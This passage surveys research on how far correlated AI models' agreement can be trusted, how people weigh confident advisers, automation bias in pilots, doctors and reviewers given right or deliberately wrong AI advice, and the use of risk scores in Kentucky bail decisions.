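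Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a minimum error rate that adding more correlated models can't reduce, much like the limit of 1/ρ. If each model is right 80% of the time and the hidden factors behind their errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an infinite panel is wrong about 12% of the time. Choosing models that fail on different questions can help, provided they are about equally accurate. Chen found that three different models of similar accuracy beat three answers from the best model by about 2.7 percentage points. When he combined models of unequal accuracy, the vote usually did worse than the best model in the group.

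### What a second model's agreement is worth

Suppose an engineer asks a model to check 1,000 statements about a plant, half of them false. The model accepts 90% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones, so it accepts 450 true and 50 false. One in ten of the statements it accepts is false. The engineer then asks a second model that is just as accurate.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models accept the same false statement. If they accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

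p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

With unrelated errors this is 1%, so both models accept only 5 of the 500 false statements. With a correlation of 0.39 it is 4.5%, so they accept 23. If errors on the true statements are correlated to the same degree, the share of false statements among those that both models accept is:

| | Share that is false |
|---|---|
| First model alone | 10% |
| Both models, unrelated errors | 1.2% |
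| Both models, correlation 0.39 | 5.1% |
| Both models, correlation 0.26 | 3.9% |
| Both models, correlation 0.39, each with half the error rate | 2.2% |

The second model's agreement halves the engineer's risk of accepting a false statement, but she might have expected it to cut the risk by nearly nine-tenths. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 models, up to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false.

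The last two rows show why switching to a different supplier is a weak remedy. Using one method of reading the models' judgements, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false statement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Using another method, that rate rose slightly. A more accurate second model usually helps more than one that differs only in who built it.

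A second model should help more if it uses different evidence. If it checks the maintenance log while the first relies on what it learned in training, a false belief from their shared training data is less likely to go unnoticed. Manrique and colleagues similarly conclude from the legal test that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding answers in authoritative sources. They did not test grounding, because they gave the models no access to such sources. The log can also be wrong, and if both models read it, they will share its errors.

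The engineer should also test both models on a set of questions with known answers to see how often they are wrong together, because she can't work this out from their separate accuracy figures. Kohli's estimates of the effective number settled after about 200 questions. As with human experts, the questions have to resemble the ones she needs answered.

Gorbett and colleagues suggest looking for contradictions when no answers are known. The engineer asks each model whether the backup pump is more reliable than the main one and, separately, whether it is no more reliable. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them, and if both models do so, they share an error. In the tests where 37% of the statements accepted by both models were false, this check could prove that at least 11% were. It misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.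 A model trained to answer such pairs consistently will rarely fail the check, even if it is often wrong.

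## Experiments on how people weigh a confident adviser

To study how far people move from their own opinion after getting advice, psychologists ask a person to estimate something, show them an adviser's estimate and then ask them to estimate again. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 Israeli students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw each question again, next to their own answer and that of an anonymous adviser, a student from an earlier study. They could keep or change their answer, and they earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average.

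Researchers measure reliance in these experiments by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a student is asked when the Suez Canal opened. He first answers 1905, the adviser says 1830, and he settles on 1885. He has moved 20 of the 75 years between the two answers, so the weight he gave the advice is 20/75, or 0.27. A weight of 0 would mean he ignored the advice, 0.5 that he averaged the two answers, and 1 that he adopted the adviser's answer. The canal opened in 1869, so moving to 1885 cut his error from 36 years to 16. Averaging the two answers would have cut it to 1.5 years.

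### Most advice gets too little weight

The average weight in Yaniv's experiment was also 0.27. The advisers were about as accurate as the students, so a weight near 0.5 would have been sensible. Using the true dates, Yaniv calculated that the best weight was 0.44 on average. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had already found the same tendency to underweight advice, which they called egocentric discounting.

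The students lost surprisingly little accuracy by discounting the advice. If two people's errors are unrelated and equally large, giving the other person's estimate a weight of w multiplies the error variance by (1 − w)² + w². A weight of 0.27 reduces the typical error by 22%, and a weight of 0.5 reduces it by 29%. The students' error fell by 20%, from 56 years to 45. Yaniv calculated that adding 0.17 to every weight would have removed only another one to three years. If the two people's errors have a correlation of 0.39, as on Cooke's panels, the theoretical reductions shrink to 13% and 17%, so discounting loses even less accuracy.

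Clients who discount a much better adviser lose much of the benefit of the advice. If the adviser's typical error is half the client's and their errors are unrelated, the best weight to give the adviser's estimate is 0.8, which cuts the client's error by 55%, while a weight of 0.27 cuts it by only 26%.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39. The true figure may be lower, because they found signs that studies with low weights were missing from the literature. The average was 0.32 when the experimenters' description made the adviser sound poor, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it made the adviser sound good. Even 0.48 is too low for an expert who really is twice as accurate as the client.

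Another of their results may matter more for risk analysis. When the adviser was described neutrally, people gave advice a weight of 0.35 on questions with one definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, but 0.55 on subjective or uncertain ones, such as share prices. Estimates of rare accidents belong with the uncertain questions, so a plant manager may discount an expert's advice less heavily than Yaniv's students did.

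Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. This fits his finding that students who knew more history gave advice less weight (0.20) than those who knew less (0.33), since the better-informed students presumably had more reasons to recall. In a second experiment, better-informed students also gave advice far from their own answer about half the weight they gave to advice close to it. That is reasonable if distant estimates are usually mistakes, but it means that an adviser with surprising news has the least influence.

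*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that the habit of discounting advice makes sense outside the laboratory, where trusting people too readily can have very bad results. The experiments leave out advisers who want to sell something, so they can't show that the habit is a mistake in general.

Individual weights also vary widely around the averages. In Yaniv's first experiment, 58% of them were about 0.3 or less and 22% were about 0.7 or more. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 answers from 49 studies and found that people usually compromise but often keep their own answer, and that in some studies they kept it more often than they compromised. An average weight of 0.3 could therefore come from ten managers who each move 30% of the way to the expert's answer, or from three who copy her and seven who ignore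 her.

### Sounding sure

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. They thought he knew more, and in the third experiment his confidence also affected how many stocks they thought he had called correctly. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb that more confident advisers know more and are right more often.

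In an invented example, two advisers each correctly predict the direction of seven stocks out of ten. One says he is 70% sure every time, and the other says 95%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.21 and 0.27. A client who follows the confidence heuristic will hire the second adviser, even though his score is worse than the 0.25 he would get by answering 50% to everything.

Trusting confident advisers more would be sensible if confidence tracked knowledge, and *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) notes that it often does to some extent. But the link can be very weak. *When Less Confidence Leads to Better Results* (Moore, 2013) describes a study in which the psychologist Gary Wells staged a theft and questioned the eyewitnesses. Jurors found the confident witnesses more persuasive, although confidence barely predicted who had identified the right person.

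Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, found that advisers selling their advice to other participants exaggerated their confidence more when they had rivals. The advisers were overconfident, and this helped them sell. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a reposted press report, describes what seems to be the same game. Buyers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds they chose one of four advisers, after seeing how sure each adviser was but not which weight they favoured. The surest advisers found the most buyers, and the advisers' answers became more precise as the game went on. This trend disappeared when each buyer had only one adviser, whose advice they could take or leave.

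If four advisers know the same amount, the one who gives the narrowest range is the most overconfident, and a market that rewards narrow ranges will select for overconfidence. A client who saw only the ranges given by Anna and Ben, the two engineers in the example of Cooke's scoring method, would probably hire Anna, whose ranges were narrower but far less accurate.

These findings are consistent with the evidence on discounting, because a client can give every adviser too little weight and still give the most to whoever sounds surest. But some people don't follow the confidence heuristic. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) also found that people who tend to think reflectively rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones.

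### When the adviser's record is visible

Confidence can make an adviser less credible once people learn how often the adviser is right. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney asked participants to choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Those with evidence of how well each witness's confidence matched the facts judged credibility by that match. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choices.

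Sah and her co-authors asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess the weights of ten people from photographs. Each participant had one of four fictional advisers, whose advice they could use to earn prizes. The adviser was either about 95% sure or about 30% sure on average, and either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them. Participants saw the true weight after each of these five. Confidence helped the accurate advisers, but participants gave low credibility ratings to the confident advisers who had been wrong.

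In a second study, participants either could not see the adviser's record or had to pay to see it. More confident advisers had more influence, whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying the records of more confident advisers, so they made the least effort to check those whose overconfidence could mislead them most.

A client who asks about reactor accidents or dam failures is usually in the same position as the people in this second study, because the adviser has no track record to show. The adviser's answers to calibration questions can provide a rough one.

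When people can see an adviser's record, they may read too much into a single error. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. An engineer whose 90% ranges are perfectly calibrated will still miss one time in ten, and a client who drops her after the first miss may replace her with someone worse.

### Adding a range to a best guess

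Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…*, tested whether people are less likely to follow advisers who admit uncertainty, as the confidence heuristic might suggest. They ran 12 experiments with 17,615 people. Participants made a prediction and then saw an adviser's best guess. In one experiment, the adviser predicted that two American football teams would score a total of 45 points, and half of the participants also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the experiments, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the adviser's, and accurate predictions earned money.

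In 11 of the 12 experiments, people followed the advice more when it came with a range. The difference was statistically significant in seven of those 11, and in the remaining experiment it was small enough to be due to chance.

| Prediction | Measure | Best guess only | With a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in football games (largest study) | Chose the advice | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| Basketball scores, one choice for all games | Chose the advice | 10.4% | 17.5% |
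| Hits in baseball games (the exception) | Chose the advice | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Strangers' preferences, 95% range | Chose the advice | 34.8% | 40.8% |
| US deaths from COVID-19 | Weight of advice | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The gain was small, typically about three percentage points. In nearly every study, people still rejected the advice more than half the time, even though the well-founded advice was more accurate than their own predictions.

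Part of the gain seems to come from people using the range to check whether their own guesses are plausible, which is a sensible use of it. In the preferences study, people whose guess lay outside the 95% range chose the advice 46% of the time, compared with 36% for people with similar guesses who never saw the range. Seeing the range made those whose guess lay inside it slightly less likely to switch to the advice, though that difference could be chance. Participants also rated the adviser's best guess as more accurate when it came with a range, although the guess was the same.

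These results are good evidence against the belief that giving an honest range reduces an adviser's influence, at least when the range is in numbers and everybody knows the outcome is uncertain. Officials therefore can't easily justify removing the range from a risk estimate before publishing it by saying that the public would otherwise stop listening. The participants were Americans recruited online, most of them predicting sport for small sums. Gaertig and Simmons did not test verbal hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", and they warn that people may tolerate uncertainty less in medical decisions.

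The experiments also don't show that a wide range is as persuasive as a narrow one. In the preferences study, the 75% and 95% ranges worked equally well, but both described the same uncertainty. An overconfident adviser would give the narrower range and claim 95% confidence in it. Radzevick and Moore's advisers competed in roughly this way, and the more confident ones won. So an expert can probably add an honest range without losing her client, but she may lose the client to a rival who gives a dishonestly narrow one.

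People can also follow advice more often without taking its uncertainty into account. Participants in Gaertig and Simmons's studies submitted a single number, so the studies can't show whether a plant manager given a range would prepare for its upper end.

### Human and machine advisers

The adviser was a statistical model in most of these 12 experiments, but the two studies with human advisers had similar results. Other researchers have directly compared how people react to humans and machines, and their results seem to conflict.

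In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, some of them wrong, tended to choose a human forecaster instead, a tendency they called algorithm aversion. According to *Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), the human forecasts had up to twice the algorithm's error, and people kept avoiding the algorithm even after seeing that it did better on average. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. People gave numerical advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm than when it was labelled as coming from other people.

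Differences in design could explain much of the conflict. Dietvorst and his colleagues found avoidance after people had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Logg's participants mostly saw only a label saying where the advice came from. Dietvorst's participants also had to choose between the algorithm's forecasts and a human's, often their own. Someone who would give the algorithm a weight of 0.4 when averaging its forecast with her own will reject it completely if she has to choose one. She may also trust an algorithm more than a stranger but trust herself more than either. She would then show appreciation in one experiment and aversion in the other.

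Gaertig and Simmons's baseball studies suggest that seeing a model's record doesn't always make people less willing to follow it. In one study, people who saw a good model's past predictions became five percentage points less likely to follow it. In an earlier one, they became nine points more likely to do so, perhaps because they learned from the past games how many hits to expect. People also became four points less likely to follow a human adviser when they saw his record, but his advice was random, so they were right to be warier.

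Experts seem to rely on algorithms less than laypeople do. Logg and her colleagues found this among professionals who made forecasts regularly, and ignoring good advice made them less accurate. Yaniv's better-informed students similarly gave advice less weight. But experts' opinions of a machine may not predict how they use its advice. In a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues, which Barot summarises, the more expert doctors rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, yet the quality of the advice affected their diagnoses about equally under either label.

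More recently, at the 2026 conference where Helmer and colleagues presented their analysis, another talk reported that people showed appreciation, and no aversion, toward both algorithmic advice and advice that combined human and machine estimates.

Language models may change the balance further, because their advice includes reasons as well as numbers. If Yaniv is right that people discount advice because they can't see the thinking behind it, they should discount a model's advice less when it comes with a page of explanation. Many users also ask a model before forming an opinion, so they have no first estimate to defend and the weight of advice can't be calculated. Few users know how often a model's answers to questions like theirs have been right, and Sah and her colleagues found that confidence persuades regardless of accuracy when people lack that information. These predictions come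 from experiments with simpler advisers, and testing them would require asking people for their own estimates before they see the model's.

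## Experiments on following wrong advice from machines

The experiments on advice mostly measured how far people moved towards an adviser, whether or not the adviser was right. A good risk tool is right more often than not, so a reviewer who always agrees with it will look competent most of the time. She improves on the tool's results only if she corrects some of its mistakes without overturning too many of its correct judgements.

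Automation bias covers errors of commission and errors of omission. Suppose the chemical plant installs a monitor that sounds an alarm when someone closes the tank's cooling valve by mistake. The operator makes an error of commission if she shuts the plant down because of a false alarm, although the temperature gauge in front of her is steady. She makes an error of omission if the valve closes, the monitor stays silent, and she doesn't notice the gauge climbing. In both cases she had the information to do better but relied on the monitor.

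### Flight simulators in the 1990s

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied both errors as computers took over more of the work in cockpits. In *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues trace both to people's habit of using the machine's signals as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves.

Professional pilots have also followed false warnings from machines. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other signs of fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. Caution doesn't explain why so few let the other signs change their minds, though some caution was reasonable because ignoring a real fire is usually worse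 than losing a healthy engine.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the participants without it did better. A similar comparison in *Automation* used the same events with and without an aid. The aid caused people to miss events that it failed to flag but modestly improved their performance on the others. Whether an aid helps overall therefore depends partly on how often it fails.

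### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance together

An error of omission also fits the table below, because the monitor's silence amounts to advice to do nothing.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Measuring only one kind of mistake can be badly misleading. Suppose the monitor is right in 90 cases out of 100. An operator who always follows it makes 10 mistakes. A warier colleague rejects half of the wrong advice, but also rejects 10 pieces of right advice. His over-reliance is half the operator's, but he makes 15 mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. Thirteen reported a measure called over-reliance, but only eight reported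 one called under-reliance.

The table has another weakness. A person who ends up agreeing with right advice may have known the answer already, in which case she didn't rely on the advice at all. In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that count only the cases where advice could have changed the result:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

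relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Ideally both would be 100%.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used these measures on 46 dermatology doctors. Each doctor answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer and the sources it cited. All the wrong advice came from the model's own mistakes, since the researchers planted none. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to the model's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where only the model was right (64%), and kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where only they were right (65%).

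The doctors thus gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 17 of those 48 cases. That is 35% of the cases where they could have done so, but only 2% of all 736 decisions. Experimenters report both kinds of percentage, and a reader who confuses them could conclude that one group of doctors is many times more gullible than another.

The doctors gained overall mainly because the model was right and they were wrong much more often than the reverse. If the 171 and 48 had been swapped and the two rates had stayed the same, the doctors would have corrected about 31 mistakes and made about 61 new ones.

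The doctors also judged whether the cited sources supported the model's answer. When the model was wrong, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did. The citations may not have caused all of this difference, because a doctor who already finds a wrong answer plausible is probably more likely to think a source supports it. Still, linking to sources didn't protect these doctors from wrong answers that seemed well supported.

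### Cadets and the public

Soldiers already use software that suggests targets. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public of about the same age from nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

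In the easier rounds with algorithmic advice, the public switched to a wrong answer because of the advice in 9.0% of trials (143 of 1,592), and the cadets did so in 3.9% (20 of 516). These totals include trials where the advice was right. In trials where it was wrong, the rates were about 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets, after adjusting for differences between the groups such as age and practice scores.

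By the researchers' count, the public rejected right advice in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. This comparison is doubtful because, if about half of the advice was right, these figures would mean that people rejected about 90% of the right advice, which is implausibly high. The count almost certainly includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The totals also fit this explanation. Each person had five easier rounds and received algorithmic advice in about 45% of rounds, which gives roughly 1,580 trials for the public, so the researchers can't have removed many cases where the advice matched the first answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

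There is stronger evidence that the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but the cause is unclear. Kahn and her co-authors suspect that military education and training in AI made the cadets more careful. But the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is about what guessing would achieve. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference, but five practice aircraft give only a rough measure of skill.

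### Right answers that changed to wrong ones

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first did this alone, then repeated it at least two weeks later with a working AI model's estimate on the screen. One method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage.

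In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (7%), the experts followed it from the right side of the line to the wrong one, and in 29 they followed it from the wrong side to the right one. On this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good. But the experts' estimates came closer to the truth on average, by about two percentage points with unlimited time and three with ten seconds. The two results are compatible because a small move across the line counts as much as a large one.

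Some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI, since an expert who judges the same image twice won't always give the same figure. To find out how many, the researchers would have needed a group that made both estimates without the AI.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced diagnoses every time, but the doctors saw them only in some consultations, chosen at random. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake in 56% of cases where the doctor could see its diagnoses and 39% of cases where the doctor could not. Much of what looked like deference was therefore the doctor and the machine making the same mistake independently. The 17-point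 difference could be due to chance, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

### Doctors who received deliberately wrong advice

Good models rarely give wrong advice, so researchers who want to study its effects often write it themselves. The best-known example is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

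| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls are very large, but they combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit from right ones. If an inexperienced radiologist would have got 60% right without suggestions, then wrong ones lowered her score by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20.

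*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a similar result for language models, from a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

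Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given altered ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. If the harm was confined to the three altered cases, the score fell by about 28 points in each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the wrong advice may have been larger still.

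The comparison group had right advice, so the 14-point drop combines any harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. One of the researchers, Qazi (2026), incorrectly describes the drop as relative to unassisted doctors in *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have an unaided baseline, and wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below it. Wrong advice can therefore be worse than none, though this doesn't show how much of the 14-point drop was harm.

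*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial in which 72 doctors received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. The trial was designed to test warnings, so both groups were given the wrong advice, and the results can't show how much harm that advice did.

### Doctors who used right advice too little

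In an experiment that the economist Nikhil Agarwal and his colleagues reported in 2023, radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI system. The system was more accurate than most of them, but seeing its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average. They gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same X-ray, so they took the system's agreement as stronger confirmation than it was.

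The two radiology experiments can be reconciled because the same doctor can follow bad advice and ignore good advice. Dratsch and colleagues compared cases with right and wrong suggestions, while Agarwal's team asked whether radiologists made good use of the AI's predictions overall. The dermatology doctors rejected 36% of the right advice they needed and followed 35% of the wrong advice they should have resisted. The two radiology experiments also presented advice differently, with Dratsch's radiologists seeing a suggested category and Agarwal's seeing probabilities. A doctor can easily adopt a category as it stands, but she has to decide for herself how far to adjust her own estimate towards a probability.

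This makes it hard to improve reliance just by telling people to trust a tool more or less. In the tumour experiments, the pathology experts moved on average about halfway from their own estimate towards the AI's. They moved less when the AI's estimate was poor, but they still moved. Trusting the AI less would have protected them from its poor estimates but reduced the benefit of its good ones. To gain on both, they would have had to tell the good estimates from the poor ones.

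### What makes people follow wrong advice

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested several possible causes of following wrong advice at once, on 2,784 people from an online panel. They checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The figures supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen them and planted the errors. The researchers scored only the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

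How hard an error was to check made the biggest difference:

| Planted error | Share of cases in which people caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

Anyone could catch the misspelt number by comparing two strings of digits, but catching the last kind of error required understanding the rules. People also spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones, averaging 54 seconds against 55. A reviewer of a risk score is in a worse position than any of them, because there is no table in which to look up the right answer.

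Requiring some participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one made them reject fewer. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others. The requirement would have looked harmful if only missed errors had been counted.

Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. The bonus was only 75 pence, but Beck and colleagues also suspect that people were already trying hard and that the task was difficult. A larger bonus would not help reviewers who can't recognize the errors.

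The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In the pathology experiment, a ten-second countdown raised the average weight experts gave the AI's estimate from 0.48 to 0.54. They followed it across the 25% line to a wrong answer equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. But those wrong answers were on average 28 percentage points from the truth with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues note that other experiments have found both more and less reliance on machines when time is short. They add that real pathologists face time pressure from long lists of cases, which a countdown may not reproduce.

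Experience generally protects people from wrong advice, though even the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms right. Experience also reduces the benefit of correct advice. More experienced pathology experts relied less on the AI, whether its estimate was good or bad. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased lists removed much of the gain. Less experienced people therefore often have the most to gain from a tool and are the least able to notice when it is wrong.

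A week or more before the emissions task, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and his co-authors did not assign these attitudes, so something else about the sceptics might explain the result.

The share of wrong figures also favoured the sceptics. Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of errors and accepts 75% of right figures, while an enthusiast catches 60% and accepts 85%. With four wrong figures in seven, the sceptic is right 75% of the time and the enthusiast 71%. If only one figure in 20 were wrong, the sceptic would still be right 75% of the time, but the enthusiast would be right 84% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that employers who want accurate reviewers should hire sceptics.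 Employers might still want sceptics if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

Whether the tool's first three figures were right or wrong had no effect on how people handled the next seven. Three figures are a short record, however, and reviewers in an office may see a tool perform well for years. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Descriptions of a tool's testing can also matter. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way, though the public made almost no distinction.

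*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate. Showing them visual explanations, which might be expected to help people spot a bad recommendation, did not remove the effect.

### Planted errors and errors in real use

Researchers who plant errors can give everyone the same wrong advice, know the right answer and collect enough cases to compare groups. Planted errors are therefore good for finding out what changes people's behaviour. They are much less useful for estimating how much harm a tool will do, which depends on how often the tool is wrong, how often the reviewer would have been right without it, and how often she then follows the wrong advice. Experiments with planted errors can estimate only the last of these, and only under the conditions of the experiment.

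Experiments that plant errors in ordinary cases probably exaggerate how often the reviewer would have been right without the tool, because real models tend to fail on hard cases, where people fail too. In the dermatology study, where the model's errors were real, the doctors' own first answers were wrong 27% of the time when the model was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. So in nearly half of the cases where the model was wrong, the doctor had no right answer to give up.

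The high rate of planted errors may have the opposite effect. Half of the recommendations were wrong for the doctors in Pakistan who received altered advice, so a doctor who caught the first error had good reason to check the rest. If Lyell and Coiera are right, people would check a tool less if it were wrong only one time in a hundred, and each of its mistakes would be more likely to get through. These experiments don't show which effect is larger.

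The results also depend on the kind of error, and errors written by researchers may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Beck and colleagues reduced this problem by copying the types of mistake that language models had made on the same task. Many experiments are also artificial in other ways. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople and seven used a simulated AI. Twenty also asked people for an answer before showing them the advice. This lets researchers calculate relative reliance, but it gives people an opinion to defend, which someone who sees a risk score at the top of a file doesn't have.

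The newer experiments also provide little evidence about errors of omission, since nearly all of them show people a piece of advice and ask for a response. Kahn and her co-authors point out that their design could not detect such errors. With a risk tool, an error of omission occurs when a child is in danger but nobody opens the file because the score is low. The best evidence on these errors still comes from the flight simulator experiments, where participants were at least watching the instruments.

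Studies of real errors avoid several of these problems, but they need to be very large. In the dermatology study, only 48 of 736 decisions tested whether a doctor would keep a right answer despite wrong advice. At that rate, collecting 500 such cases would take about 7,700 decisions, and more if the model were more accurate.

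## What happened where risk tools were put into use

Courts and child-protection agencies have used risk tools in many thousands of decisions, so their records contain far more real errors than any experiment. But the records seldom show what the right decision would have been, because nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and field studies must work around it.

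*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports that the risk tools in American courts mostly use simple, old statistical methods to turn facts such as age and criminal record into a score. It cites a review of six pretrial tools. When one defendant later got into trouble and another didn't, the tools gave the first a higher score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Very few studies check the tools' calibration.

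### Judges who overruled the score

Kentucky's courts have scored defendants before trial since 1976. On the scale in force from March 2011, which the Minneapolis Fed reproduces, 0–5 points meant low risk, 6–13 moderate and 14–24 high. In June 2011 a new state policy required judges to consider the score and recommended that they not set money bail (a payment in return for release) for anyone at low or moderate risk.

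Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the release rate rose by only 4 percentage points, when it would have risen by 37 if judges had always followed the recommendations. The median judge overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Megan Stevenson's longer study of the policy, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that bail decisions changed a good deal at first, but that judges then gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose with the extra releases.

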